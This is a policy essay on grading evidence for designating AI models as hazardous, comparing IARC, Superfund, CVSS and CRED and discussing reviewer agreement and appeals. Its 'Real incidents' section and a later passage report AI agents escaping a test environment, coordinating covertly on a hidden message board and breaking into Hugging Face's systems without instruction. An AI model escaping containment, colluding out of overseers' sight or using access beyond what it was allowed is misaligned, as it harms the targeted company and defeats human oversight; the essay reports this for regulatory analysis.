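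The trial does not rule out that AI helps novices. The researchers had planned it assuming that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would succeed. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers later pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

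IARC's grade of "evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity" requires several high-quality studies whose results have narrow ranges with upper limits close to no effect. The trial's range extends to more than twice the success rate, so its result wouldn't qualify. On IARC's scale it would be inadequate evidence, or perhaps limited evidence of a modest benefit if the regulator accepted an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance.

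The trial also left out some difficult parts of a real project, such as buying materials and setting up a laboratory, so even a clear benefit would not have shown that a novice could make a weapon. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier AI, because models and users' skills keep improving. The trial ended in August 2025, and developers had released newer models by the time the results appeared in February 2026. IARC can rely on a decades-old study of benzene, but a regulator can't assume that a trial of one model applies to its successor.

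### Real incidents

A real incident can provide some of the evidence that simulations miss. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how OpenAI models escaped a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to attack the company. They gained full control of one server and obtained a limited amount of private data. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a secret message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

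The break-in is strong evidence that the models could compromise a real company's systems, which no simulated network could establish. It is much weaker evidence about how often similar models would do so. The model mainly responsible was an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. The test conditions may also have mattered. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among them. OpenAI thinks that the agents' persistence on seemingly impossible tasks contributed to the attack. A released model with stronger safeguards and ordinary tasks might behave differently.

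Outside investigators could examine only part of this. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI, and say in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that their scope was 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Either way, the investigation didn't cover the first message on the board, in May, or most of the attack on OpenAI's own network, which lasted until 19 July.

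To find the causes, researchers would have to rule out other explanations, as IARC's experts do. METR says that independent investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. With that access, AI researchers could repeat the incident under different conditions without harming anyone, which cancer researchers can't do.

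### How developers act on evidence of different strengths

Developers already distinguish between suspecting a hazard and finding one. According to Reuters, OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. By 26 August, OpenAI was strengthening safeguards across its research systems, partly because of Astra's capabilities. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, the company said Astra was its first model at the Critical cyber level.

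OpenAI therefore took precautions based on the weaker finding more than three weeks before it made the stronger one. This seems sensible, but "cannot rule out" alone is a poor standard for a regulator. Nobody can rule out a dangerous ability in an untested model, so the standard could cover almost any new model. A regulator would also need to require some positive evidence, such as a high score on a relevant test.

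Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known kinds of weapon and the more severe CB-2 for novel ones, and makes a separate finding on each. Its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. Two thresholds are more informative than one, because a model can be a serious concern without posing the most severe danger. But outsiders can't tell from a finding alone how strong the evidence is. An IARC-style grade for each finding would show them.

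### An illustrative grading table

The following scheme is an illustration, and no regulator uses it. It grades the evidence for one specific claim about one version of a model. Evidence that falls short of "limited" is inadequate.

| Kind of evidence | Sufficient | Limited |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents and trials with people | Investigators trace a real attack to the model, or a large trial finds a clear effect | The model seems to have contributed, but other explanations remain |
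| Simulated attacks | The model completes at least two different simulations as hard as the claim requires | The model completes only one, or the simulations are too easy |
| Benchmarks and expert probing | The model does well on expert-level tests under any reasonable scoring rule | The result depends on the scoring rule or on one tester's impression |

The hazard is *established* if the evidence from incidents or trials is sufficient. It is *probable* if at least two of three conditions hold: limited evidence from incidents or trials, sufficient evidence from simulations, and sufficient evidence from benchmarks or probing. It is *possible* if only one holds, and *not classifiable* if none do.

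Suppose a regulator uses this table to grade Claude Mythos Preview and has only AISI's two reports. The claim is that the model can take over a small, undefended company network once it has access. The regulator has no incidents or trials to consider. The version that AISI tested first succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level cyber tasks, which is arguably sufficient evidence from benchmarks. But it completed only one of the two simulations, so the evidence from simulations is limited, and the regulator would grade the hazard as possible. The newer version completed both simulations, so the regulator would grade the hazard as probable.

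If the claim is that the model can take over a *well-defended* network, the hazard rates only as "possible" for either version, because neither simulation had active defenders. A regulator that announced just that "Mythos Preview is a probable cyber hazard" would leave out the most important part of the finding.

Small changes to the scheme would also change the result. If a cautious regulator required tests by two separate organisations, AISI's simulations would count as limited evidence and the newer version would drop back to "possible". IARC won't put an agent in Group 2A based on animal and laboratory evidence unless some of that evidence involves humans or human cells. An equivalent rule for AI might require evidence from at least one real system. That would make "probable" more reliable, but regulators would have to wait for an incident or run tests on real networks with their owners'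 permission.

A regulator would also need a separate scale for severity. A model that can certainly deface websites would be an established hazard and a model that might help someone start a pandemic would be only a possible hazard, but most people would worry more about the second.

### Should weak evidence of grave harm be enough?

Supporters of precaution think that a regulator should act on weak evidence when the possible harm is severe and hard to undo. The simplest version of the argument compares costs. If a restriction would prevent the harm, it is worth imposing when

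probability of harm × size of harm > cost of the restriction

Suppose an attack would cause $50 billion in damage, and delaying the model would cost $100 million. The delay is worthwhile if the probability of the attack is above 0.2 per cent. A regulator that waited until the attack was more likely than not would accept an expected loss of up to $25 billion to save $100 million.

The Hugging Face break-in also supports acting early. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. One of its teams had noticed messages on the board and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not realise how significant the messages were. At the time, each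 sign might have been graded no higher than "limited", so waiting for sufficient evidence would have delayed action until the attack.

Opponents can reply that hindsight makes these signs look more useful than they were. Companies see many odd results in testing, and most presumably lead to no harm. If each could lead to a designation, regulators would restrict many harmless models. A developer that tested its models thoroughly would also produce more weak evidence against itself than one that didn't, which would strengthen the incentive Ball and Ramakrishnan described to avoid testing.

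The cost comparison is also of limited help because it needs a probability that nobody can estimate well. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation rule that a catastrophic failure should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Aviation engineers can draw on long records of flights and failures, but an AI regulator has no such record and probably couldn't tell a 0.1 per cent chance of an attack from a 1 per cent chance. In the example above, that difference determines whether the delay is worthwhile.

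The formula also leaves out harm that the restriction might cause, such as delaying defenders who would have used the model to fix their systems. A regulator should include that harm, though it is nearly as hard to estimate as the restriction's benefit.

Better evidence won't settle the dispute entirely, because people can read the same result differently. The laboratory trial's statistical model gives a probability of about 85 per cent that AI makes novices more likely to succeed on a typical task. Someone who favours precaution could call that ample reason to act, given the harm a weapon might cause. Someone who wants sufficient evidence would answer that the planned comparison found no benefit and that the likely effect is small. Both accept the data but disagree about how much uncertainty to tolerate. Koessler and colleagues treat that as a value judgement, and consider regulators the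 most legitimate people to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

The two sides could compromise by matching the response to the grade, much as OpenAI did with Astra. A possible hazard could justify further tests, closer monitoring or a short delay, none of which is very burdensome or hard to reverse. A long halt would require at least a probable hazard. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators leave a similar middle ground, treating a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

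This compromise works less well for open models. Once a developer publishes a model's files, nobody can recall them, so a regulator can't start with light measures and tighten them as the evidence improves. The case for acting on weak evidence is therefore strongest before an open release, at least for a delay long enough to run better tests. The same evidence would justify much less against a closed model, which its developer can withdraw. The proposals that require a finding of imminent danger would make even a short delay difficult, because the government would need evidence of how soon the model could cause harm as well as what it can do.

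## Do different reviewers reach the same designation?

Two officials could read the same file on an AI model, apply the same criteria and disagree about whether to designate it as hazardous. If that happened often, a developer's legal duties would depend partly on which official got the file. Researchers have measured this kind of disagreement among people who assess threatened species, toxicity studies and software flaws, but apparently not among people who designate AI models.

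### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two reviewers reach the same result. Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 100 models:

| | Reviewer B designates | Reviewer B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A designates | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Reviewer A does not | 4 | 88 | 92 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 4 + 88 = 92 models, so raw agreement is 92 per cent, but 88 of those are models that neither reviewer thought hazardous. When one reviewer designates a model, the other agrees only half the time.

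Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If each reviewer had picked 8 models at random, both would have designated a given model with probability 0.08 × 0.08, and neither would have with probability 0.92 × 0.92. Together these come to 0.853, so random picking would give about 85 per cent agreement. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the reviewers covered:

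kappa = (0.92 − 0.853) ÷ (1 − 0.853) = 0.46

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers label the values in between differently, but many would call 0.46 moderate.

Kappa is low here because designations are rare. If the reviewers had both designated 46 models, both rejected 46 and split on the other 8, raw agreement would still be 92 per cent, but chance agreement would be only 50 per cent and kappa would be 0.84. Some statisticians dislike this property because it makes kappa hard to compare between groups with different designation rates. A regulator should therefore publish both raw agreement and kappa, along with the number of models each reviewer designated.

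### Species and toxicity studies

Conservation bodies classify species by written rules, much as a regulator might classify models. Regan, Burgman and colleagues (2005), in *The consistency of extinction risk classification protocols*, tested three widely used sets of rules, including those of the World Conservation Union, which publishes the Red List of threatened species. Assessors have to estimate uncertain quantities, such as population size, and users of the rules usually treat the results as exact. Different assessors working from the same information rated some species anywhere from low risk to high risk.

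In a related test, *Protocol for listing threatened species can forecast extinction* (Keith, McCarthy and colleagues, 2004) compared eight assessors' judgments with what actually happened to 18 pairs of bird and mammal species. In each pair, one species had gone extinct and the other had survived. Some assessors did much better than others.

Chemical regulators face a similar problem one step earlier, when they decide which laboratory studies to trust. Many use a method that Klimisch and colleagues proposed in 1997, which sorts studies into "reliable without restrictions", "reliable with restrictions", "not reliable" and "not assignable", for studies whose reports leave out too much to judge. Regulators generally accept only studies in the first two categories. In *Criteria for Reporting and Evaluating ecotoxicity Data (CRED)*, Kase, Korkaric and colleagues (2016) compared this method with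 a more detailed one of their own, CRED. The draft they tested had 19 criteria for reliability, with guidance on each.

Between them, 75 risk assessors from 12 countries judged eight studies of how chemicals affect fish, water fleas, algae and other water plants. In late 2012, 62 of them applied the old Klimisch method to two studies each. A few months later, 54 applied the new method, CRED, to two different studies each. On average, each study got about 15 judgements under Klimisch and 13 under CRED.

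Twenty assessors used the Klimisch method to rate a study of trout eggs exposed to the industrial chemical nonylphenol. Nine called it reliable with restrictions and 11 called it not reliable. Two assessors chosen at random would have agreed about half the time, so a regulator's decision to use the study would have depended largely on who assessed it.

Kase and colleagues measured consistency as the share of assessors who chose the most popular category minus the average share of the other two, excluding "not assignable". If assessors split 70, 20 and 10 per cent, for example, consistency is 70 − 15 = 55 per cent. Average consistency was 45 per cent with the old Klimisch method and 56 per cent with the new CRED method. This means that, among assessors who reached a conclusion, about 63 per cent chose the most popular category with Klimisch and 71 per cent with CRED.

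The researchers chose studies they expected to fall near the line between reliable and not reliable, so assessors would probably agree more often on a typical study. A regulator of AI models would also face its hardest decisions near the line between hazardous and not hazardous.

### Software flaws

The closest parallel to a weighted score for AI models is probably the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which companies use to decide how quickly to fix software flaws. An analyst answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker could exploit it over a network, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores of 9 and above count as critical. Because the formula is fixed, two analysts get different scores only if they answer the questions differently.

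In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 professional CVSS users to score flaws from written descriptions. Each participant scored four of the eight flaws. The researchers looked closely at three of the scoring questions: the attack vector (how near the attacker has to get), user interaction (whether a victim has to do something), and scope (whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component). The official documentation implies a correct answer to each.

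| Question and flaw | Chose the official answer | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector, Google Chrome | About 70% | 0.33 |
| Attack vector, Adobe Acrobat | About 60% | 0.21 |
| Attack vector, intercepted network traffic | About 60% | 0.75 |
| User interaction, malicious link | 76% | 0.25 |
| User interaction, malicious code stored on a website | 58% | 0.02 |
| Scope, the two website flaws above | About 40% | 0.04 |
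| Scope, three other flaws | About 60% | 0.04 to 0.08 |

Finn's coefficient compares the spread of the answers with the spread expected from random answers. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and close to 0 for answers that look random. On most of these questions, professionals agreed little more than they would have by guessing. One participant wrote that asking 10 people for their opinion on scope would produce answers as random as coin tosses.

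The intercepted-traffic flaw has a much higher coefficient than the Acrobat flaw, although about 60 per cent chose the official answer for both. This is because Finn's coefficient penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The two most popular answers for intercepted traffic are next to each other on a four-step scale, while those for Acrobat are two steps apart. Anyone measuring agreement on AI models would have to decide beforehand how much the size of a disagreement matters. If designation is all or nothing, a small disagreement that crosses the cut-off matters as much as a large one.

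Participants were also inconsistent when they rated the same flaw twice. Nine months later, 59 of them scored two of the same flaws again, along with two they had not seen. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 were in a different severity band, and 68 per cent of participants changed the band for at least one flaw. The descriptions were the same, so the changes must have come from the participants, who may, for example, have interpreted a question differently the second time.

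Some participants also chose answers to get the result they wanted. One reported choosing an answer arbitrarily to force a low score, because the honest answer gave a total that seemed too high. A regulator would have trouble spotting this in a finished scoresheet, since every entry would look like an ordinary judgement. Reviewers who could see a model's running total might do the same when it fell just above or below the cut-off.

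These results probably overstate how often CVSS users disagree. Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose common flaws and questions that experienced users had described as troublesome. Participants worked alone, though more than half said colleagues always or often reviewed their scores at work. Scoring a flaw also typically takes about five minutes, while officials would presumably spend days or weeks assessing a frontier model. But more time would not have clarified what "scope" meant, and many of the proposed criteria for AI models, such as autonomy, are at least as vague.

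### Superfund scorers

No one appears to have published a study comparing the Hazard Ranking System scores that several people gave the same Superfund site file. This gap is surprising, because EPA has used the system since 1982, and it limits what AI regulators can learn from the system.

Some scorers are new to the system, and EPA's *Hazard ranking system guidance manual. Fact sheet* recommends the manual especially to them, as a reference while they learn. EPA's review of each score probably removes many mistakes, but a reviewer who has already seen the first score isn't an independent second scorer.

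The closest thing to evidence on whether reviewers agree is the 79 sites that EPA had proposed and then rejected by 1991. The list held more than 1,200 sites when the National Academies reviewed the system a few years later. So few rejections might mean that most scores hold up, but the 79 is only a rough count of scoring errors. It includes sites that EPA rejected for reasons unrelated to scoring, and it misses any that a scorer wrongly placed below the cut-off, because the public comments concerned only proposed sites.

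Scorers probably agree on some entries much more than on others. They should get the same toxicity value when they look up arsenic, but they might disagree about whether the arsenic came from the site or how much waste an old factory buried. Even the toxicity rules were ambiguous after the 1990 revision. The National Academies point out that the rules gave a substance a value of 0 if it had no data on long-term effects, but also required scorers to use its short-term toxicity instead.

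One such disagreement can decide whether a site near the cut-off qualifies. The disused factory in the earlier example scored 28.8 because 22 people drank contaminated water. If another scorer concluded that a household of four used a different well, the site would score 24.5 and not qualify.

### Why agencies disagreed about glyphosate

Whole agencies can also disagree. In 2015 IARC classified glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, as probably carcinogenic. Later that year the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans. The European Chemicals Agency decided in 2017 that the evidence did not justify classifying it as a carcinogen, and EPA called it "not likely" to cause cancer in people. The dispute had at least three causes, and only one was a difference in judgement.

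**The reviewers used different sets of studies.** IARC uses only publicly available evidence. EFSA and EPA also considered unpublished studies that manufacturers had submitted to get their products approved. IARC's experts considered research on commercial weedkillers, which contain other ingredients, while EFSA concentrated on glyphosate itself.

Reviewers can reach different conclusions because they ask different questions. IARC assesses hazard, while a joint panel of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization assessed risk in 2016. The panel concluded that people were unlikely to get cancer from glyphosate in their food, which is compatible with IARC's conclusion. The difference between hazard and risk explains less of the dispute between IARC and EFSA, since EFSA's conclusion was also about hazard.

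IARC and EFSA also interpreted some of the same experiments differently. In certain mouse studies, tumours became more common as the dose rose, and IARC's experts treated this trend as evidence that the substance can cause cancer. EFSA gave the trend little weight, partly because no single group of dosed mice differed significantly from the undosed mice, and partly because untreated mice in other experiments had developed tumours at similar rates. In studies of people, IARC found limited evidence of a link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, while EFSA considered the evidence weaker.

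The agencies differed in all three respects at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. An agency can also depart from its own rules. In 2022 a US appeals court set aside EPA's conclusion on cancer, finding that it was insufficiently supported and didn't follow the agency's own guidelines.

AI regulators could easily produce a similar dispute. The US National Security Agency might designate a model that the European Commission had not. The NSA would be assessing the model's cyber capabilities, using classified test results that the Commission had never seen, while the Commission would be comparing the model with the most advanced general-purpose ones. Conflicting decisions would then be weak evidence of the quality of either agency's reviewers. To measure that, researchers would have to give all the reviewers the same file and the same question.

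### What is known about reviewers of AI

The available evidence on AI is about developers' safety frameworks. Several groups have graded the companies, with conflicting results. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta a weighted rating of 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. They note that another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent.

The groups were grading different things. Stelling and colleagues scored only the commitments in companies' frameworks, and they marked Google DeepMind down for discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch considered a wider range of safety practices. As with glyphosate, the conflicting results don't show whether two people applying the same criteria would disagree. Stelling and colleagues concede that reasonable evaluators might reach different scores on their scale, particularly where a framework's wording is ambiguous.

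Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, propose a scheme that would allow a proper test. Graders would give each framework a mark from A to F on seven criteria:

- credibility, or how likely the framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it
- robustness to mistakes and surprises
- feasibility
- compliance, or how likely the company is to keep its commitments
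- empowerment of the staff who carry it out
- transparency
- external scrutiny

The rubric breaks its seven criteria into 21 indicators, such as whether a company's framework includes safety margins and whether outside auditors check how the company follows it. The proposal recommends grading the seven criteria, because grading all 21 indicators would take too long and a single grade for the whole framework would hide too much.

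The proposal acknowledges that graders may score inconsistently, because many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively and the six grades may be hard to tell apart. The grades run from A, which means any further improvement would be marginal, to F, which means almost every part needs work. Two graders could agree on what a framework contains and still give it a B and a C because their standards differ.

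Alaga and colleagues suggest that graders could apply their rubric through a survey of independent experts, ideally more than 20. A report on the survey could give the spread of grades on each criterion as well as the average, which would show where the experts disagreed. But they did not test the method, so they have no results on agreement. The rubric also grades companies' policies rather than their models, so graders who agreed perfectly about a company's framework might still disagree about whether its latest model was hazardous.

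Alaga and colleagues mention a survey in which AI experts agreed to a remarkable extent with statements about good safety practice. This is encouraging, but agreement on general principles is easier to reach than agreement on particular cases. Most toxicologists would presumably agree that a study should report the doses it used, yet the assessors in the CRED test disagreed about which studies were reliable.

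Results from different testers of the same AI model also don't show whether reviewers would reach the same designation, because testers such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute test different abilities. METR alone produced three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol by using different rules for handling cheating. These estimates suggest that two reviewers who chose their own rules could disagree widely about one model, but they don't show how often that would happen.

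The EU's scientific panel could supply some of the first real evidence on whether reviewers agree. It needs a majority to issue an alert about a model, so its members will have to vote. If the European Commission published how the votes split, outsiders could see how often the experts disagreed. However, the votes would not be independent if members had discussed the model first.

### An experiment on designating models

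A direct test would not be very expensive. Researchers could prepare files on 40 models, each with the same headings: training compute, test results, safeguards, number of users, and known incidents. They would remove model and developer names as far as possible. There aren't enough current frontier models, so some files would have to describe older or invented models.

Suppose researchers randomly divided 24 reviewers from regulators, universities and testing organisations into three groups of eight. One group would apply the EU's seven criteria, another a weighted score, and the third a table of evidence grades with a rule for when to designate. Reviewers would work alone. Because everyone would have the same files and be assigned a method at random, a large difference in how often reviewers in each group agreed with each other would probably be due to the method.

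The reviewers should record each intermediate judgement as well as the final decision. If two of them disagreed about whether to designate a model, the researchers could then see whether the reviewers had interpreted a test result differently or only weighted it differently. A clearer definition might fix the first problem, and a set weight might fix the second. Because the CVSS users often changed their own ratings, the reviewers should also judge ten of the files again six months later, in a different order.

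The choice of models strongly affects how precisely agreement can be measured. With 100 randomly chosen models and the results in the first table, the 95 per cent range for kappa would run from roughly 0.1 to 0.8, or from near-chance to very good agreement, because so few models would be designated. If about half of the 100 models were likely to be designated and the reviewers still disagreed on 8, the range would shrink to roughly 0.7 to 0.95.

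The researchers should therefore include many more borderline and hazardous models than a regulator would normally see. They would have to report agreement separately for easy and hard cases, because a single figure from this sample wouldn't predict agreement in ordinary work. It would also be useful to have a few reviewers apply a compute threshold to the same files. They should agree almost perfectly, and comparing their agreement with that of the other reviewers would show how much consistency a regulator loses by using judgement.

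### What improves agreement

Clearer criteria have the best evidence for making reviewers more consistent, though the measured gain is modest. The more detailed CRED method raised reviewers' average consistency from 45 to 56 per cent on reliability, and from 36 to 43 per cent on relevance, meaning whether a study suits the regulator's purpose. But consistency on reliability fell for three of the eight studies. With so few studies and such uneven results, chance could explain much of the gain.

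The CRED result also calls for caution because the measure of consistency left out "not assignable" judgements, whose share rose from 6 to 20 per cent. In the trout study, for instance, three assessors using CRED chose "reliable with restrictions", three chose "not reliable" and four chose "not assignable". Declining to judge a poorly reported study is often the right decision, but it doesn't help a regulator that has to decide by a certain date whether to designate a model.

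The assessors' confidence rose more than their agreement did. About 80 per cent felt confident or very confident in their CRED judgements of reliability, compared with 60 per cent under the old method. A regulator that tested new criteria only by asking whether its staff liked them might overestimate the improvement.

Even with detailed criteria, assessors had to use a lot of judgement. One called a study unreliable although it met 90 per cent of the criteria, while another accepted a study that met 47 per cent. Both may have been right, because one serious flaw can outweigh many strengths. A list of criteria for AI models would need to specify which failures or dangers are decisive by themselves.

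The evidence that **training** helps is weaker. In the CVSS survey, people who had taken an official course were no more accurate, and neither were people with more years of experience. But only 11 participants had taken the course on the current version and 13 the course on the previous one, too few to detect a moderate benefit. An earlier CVSS study did find that accuracy rose with experience.

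Consulting the documentation while scoring seems to help more. Participants who said they did this at work gave more correct answers, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and those who knew how the documentation resolved seven tricky cases also did better. Careful people may be more likely to read instructions, so the documentation may not account for the whole difference. About 30 per cent of participants had never read it. The guidance was spread over three documents, and Wunder and colleagues suggest building more of it into the online calculator that most analysts use. A regulator could do the same by putting worked examples next to each question on its scoring form.

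In **blind double scoring**, two reviewers judge every case without seeing each other's results. None of these studies measured its effect. It would show the regulator which cases the reviewers disagreed about, though it wouldn't make them agree more. In the example of 100 models, they would disagree about 8, and a third reviewer could settle those.

The regulator could instead adopt a rule for disputes. With the same reviews, it would designate 12 models if one reviewer's pick were enough and 4 if both reviewers had to pick the model. The choice of rule therefore determines how the regulator trades false positives against false negatives. If a developer is about to release a model openly, there is a good argument for acting on one reviewer's concern, at least until a third reviewer has looked at the file.

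The double scoring has to be blind to be worth much. Both EPA's reviewers and the second pair of researchers who checked SaferAI's ratings could see the original scores. Such a check catches obvious errors and takes less work than blind scoring, but people tend to stay close to a number they have already seen, so it can overstate agreement.

Some direct evidence supports using panels. Keith and colleagues found that a consensus among assessors performed better than individuals, and that assessors did better when they recorded how uncertain their estimates were. A regulator could use both findings by asking each expert for a range, such as a 20 to 40 per cent success rate for a type of attack, before the panel meets.

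The panel could reach consensus through the Delphi method, which an EPA working group used for some of the Superfund weights. Alaga and colleagues suggest using it with a workshop between the rounds of grading. They warn that participants may defer to the most prominent experts instead of following the best arguments. That seems especially dangerous if one of the experts works for the model's developer. If the regulator kept the first-round grades, it could see who changed their mind and measure how much the panel had agreed before the discussion.

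On this evidence, a regulator should start with worked examples and clear definitions, use blind double scoring to find disputed cases, and convene panels only for those. Panels are too slow and expensive to use for every model, and they would add little on easy cases.

### Why agreement does not prove accuracy

When two reviewers disagree about whether a model meets a definition, at least one of them is wrong. In the example of 100 models, they disagree on 8, so they make at least 8 mistakes between them, or an average of at least 4 each. The true number could be far higher, because they may both be wrong about models on which they agree.

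In the CVSS survey, about 60 per cent of participants answered that the two website flaws did not affect anything beyond the flawed component, but according to the official documentation they did. Participants gave roughly the same mix of answers for every flaw, regardless of which answer was correct, which suggests that many answered out of habit.

A panel would reduce individual slips but make this sort of error, a misunderstanding that most reviewers share, worse. If each of seven reviewers is independently right 70 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 87 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, as on the website flaws, the majority will be right about 29 per cent of the time, and a larger panel will do worse still.

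Better criteria can even reveal that a consensus was wrong. The CRED test included an industry report on how the hormone estrone affects zebrafish. Everyone who used the Klimisch method rated it reliable, with or without restrictions. Of 19 other assessors who used the more detailed criteria, 12 rejected it, citing flaws such as missing control data and possible loss of the test substance. Kase and colleagues note that the Klimisch method favours industry studies done to official laboratory standards, and that assessors sometimes accept these automatically despite obvious flaws.

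AI reviewers could agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, while all making the same mistake about a polished report from a well-known laboratory. For example, they might all accept a developer's finding that its model can't carry out a certain attack without noticing that the testers had given the model too few tools.

To measure accuracy, researchers need cases with known outcomes, such as the extinct and surviving species that Keith and colleagues used. For AI, they could assemble unnamed files on older models, using only the evidence available at release, and ask reviewers which models they would have designated. They could then compare the answers with what people later managed to do with each model. The comparison would be imperfect, because capable attackers may never have used a dangerous model, and reviewers might recognise a famous one from its file. But unlike a measure of agreement,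 it could reveal dangers that every reviewer had overlooked.

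## Who checks a designation, and how can it be contested or withdrawn?

Reviewers can agree about a model and still be wrong, so someone outside the deciding body needs a way to find and correct the mistake. The main regimes differ widely in how far they allow this.

| Regime | Who sets the standard | Who applies it | Who can appeal | How a listing ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superfund | EPA, by public regulation | EPA | Site owners and others affected, in a federal appeals court | EPA deletes the site, or the court overturns the listing |
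| EU AI Act, models designated by the Commission | EU legislators, though the Commission can amend the criteria | The Commission | The provider, in the EU's General Court | The Commission reassesses the model, or the court annuls the decision |
| Executive Order 14409 | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, in a classified process | The NSA's director | No procedure in the order | No procedure in the order |
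| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Congress | The Secretary of Commerce | The developer, at a hearing and then in federal court | The emergency order expires, or the Secretary or a court lifts it |

These appeals mostly help people who object to a designation. Someone who thinks a regulator has wrongly left a model off the list has fewer options. Residents can petition EPA to investigate a site, and the EU's scientific panel can send the Commission an alert, but Executive Order 14409 has no equivalent.

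### Challenging a Superfund listing

Anyone who wants to overturn a Superfund listing has 90 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In *Eagle-Picher Industries, Inc. v. U.S. E.P.A.* (1985), companies that owned some of the first listed sites tried to overturn their listings by challenging the Hazard Ranking System, which EPA used to score sites. The court ruled that they were too late. EPA had adopted the system in July 1982, but the companies had waited nearly 14 months for the final list because they assumed they had nothing to challenge until then.

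The court added that the companies would have lost anyway, because EPA's system was reasonable for its purpose. EPA knew the system had technical limits, but Congress had wanted a quick and fairly cheap way to find sites that might need further action. In a companion decision the same day, summarised in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Eagle-Picher Industries, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1985), the court upheld the listing of sites with mining waste, ash from power plants and disused uranium mills.

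A similar deadline for challenging an AI scoring formula would favour the largest developers, which monitor every draft rule. A start-up that had no frontier model when the regulator adopted the formula might not realise that it needed to sue before the deadline.

The court did overturn a listing in *Genuine Parts Co. v. Envtl. Prot. Agency* (Edwards, 2018). The site was a plume of contaminated ground water beneath more than 20 acres of Indianapolis, which EPA traced to a car-parts business and a former shopping centre with a dry cleaner. Two aquifers, layers of ground that hold water, lie under the site. Scorers must treat aquifers as one if contamination can move between them within two miles of its source, and as separate if the data don't establish a connection. EPA treated these two as one, which gave the ground water pathway the maximum score of 100 and the site a score of 50. If EPA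 had scored them separately, the site would not have qualified for listing.

Three diagrams in EPA's file appeared to show a layer of clay or mixed sediment separating the aquifers. The owners cited them in their comments, but EPA listed the site without addressing them. Its lawyers later argued that the layer was just part of the upper aquifer. The court refused to consider that explanation, because a court can uphold a rule only for the reasons the agency gave when making it. It cancelled the listing and sent the case back to EPA, which was free to look for better evidence that the aquifers were connected. The site was still contaminated, so the owners' victory didn't mean it was safe.

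The owners lost their other argument, that EPA should not have counted wells serving more than 96,000 people because evidence suggested that the ground water flowed away from the wells. The scoring system uses distance and doesn't require EPA to consider the direction of flow, which the agency thought too expensive to measure for a first screening. The judges accepted that the formula could be crude, but they objected to EPA ignoring evidence when applying it.

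Owners rarely have such a strong case. Jaffe (2018), in *Just How Arbitrary Does EPA Have to Be*, wrote that EPA "has to work pretty hard to lose these cases". EPA also lost a case over a county landfill in Maryland, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Anne Arundel County v. EPA* (1992). More recently, though, the D.C. Circuit (2022) rejected a challenge to a listing and refused to let the challengers add evidence that they said EPA had overlooked.

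The Indianapolis owners won because they could read EPA's file and because EPA had a duty to answer serious comments on it. A developer whose model the NSA designated might have neither advantage. A court might also decline to hear the developer's case, on the ground that a voluntary scheme doesn't legally require it to do anything.

Court review can be slow, too. The Indianapolis ruling came 20 months after EPA listed the site, and a developer might replace a frontier model in that time. Judges can act faster by suspending a decision while they consider the case. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* notes that on 26 March 2026, less than two months after Hegseth's announcement, Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its dispute over the supply-chain designation.

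### Deleting a Superfund site

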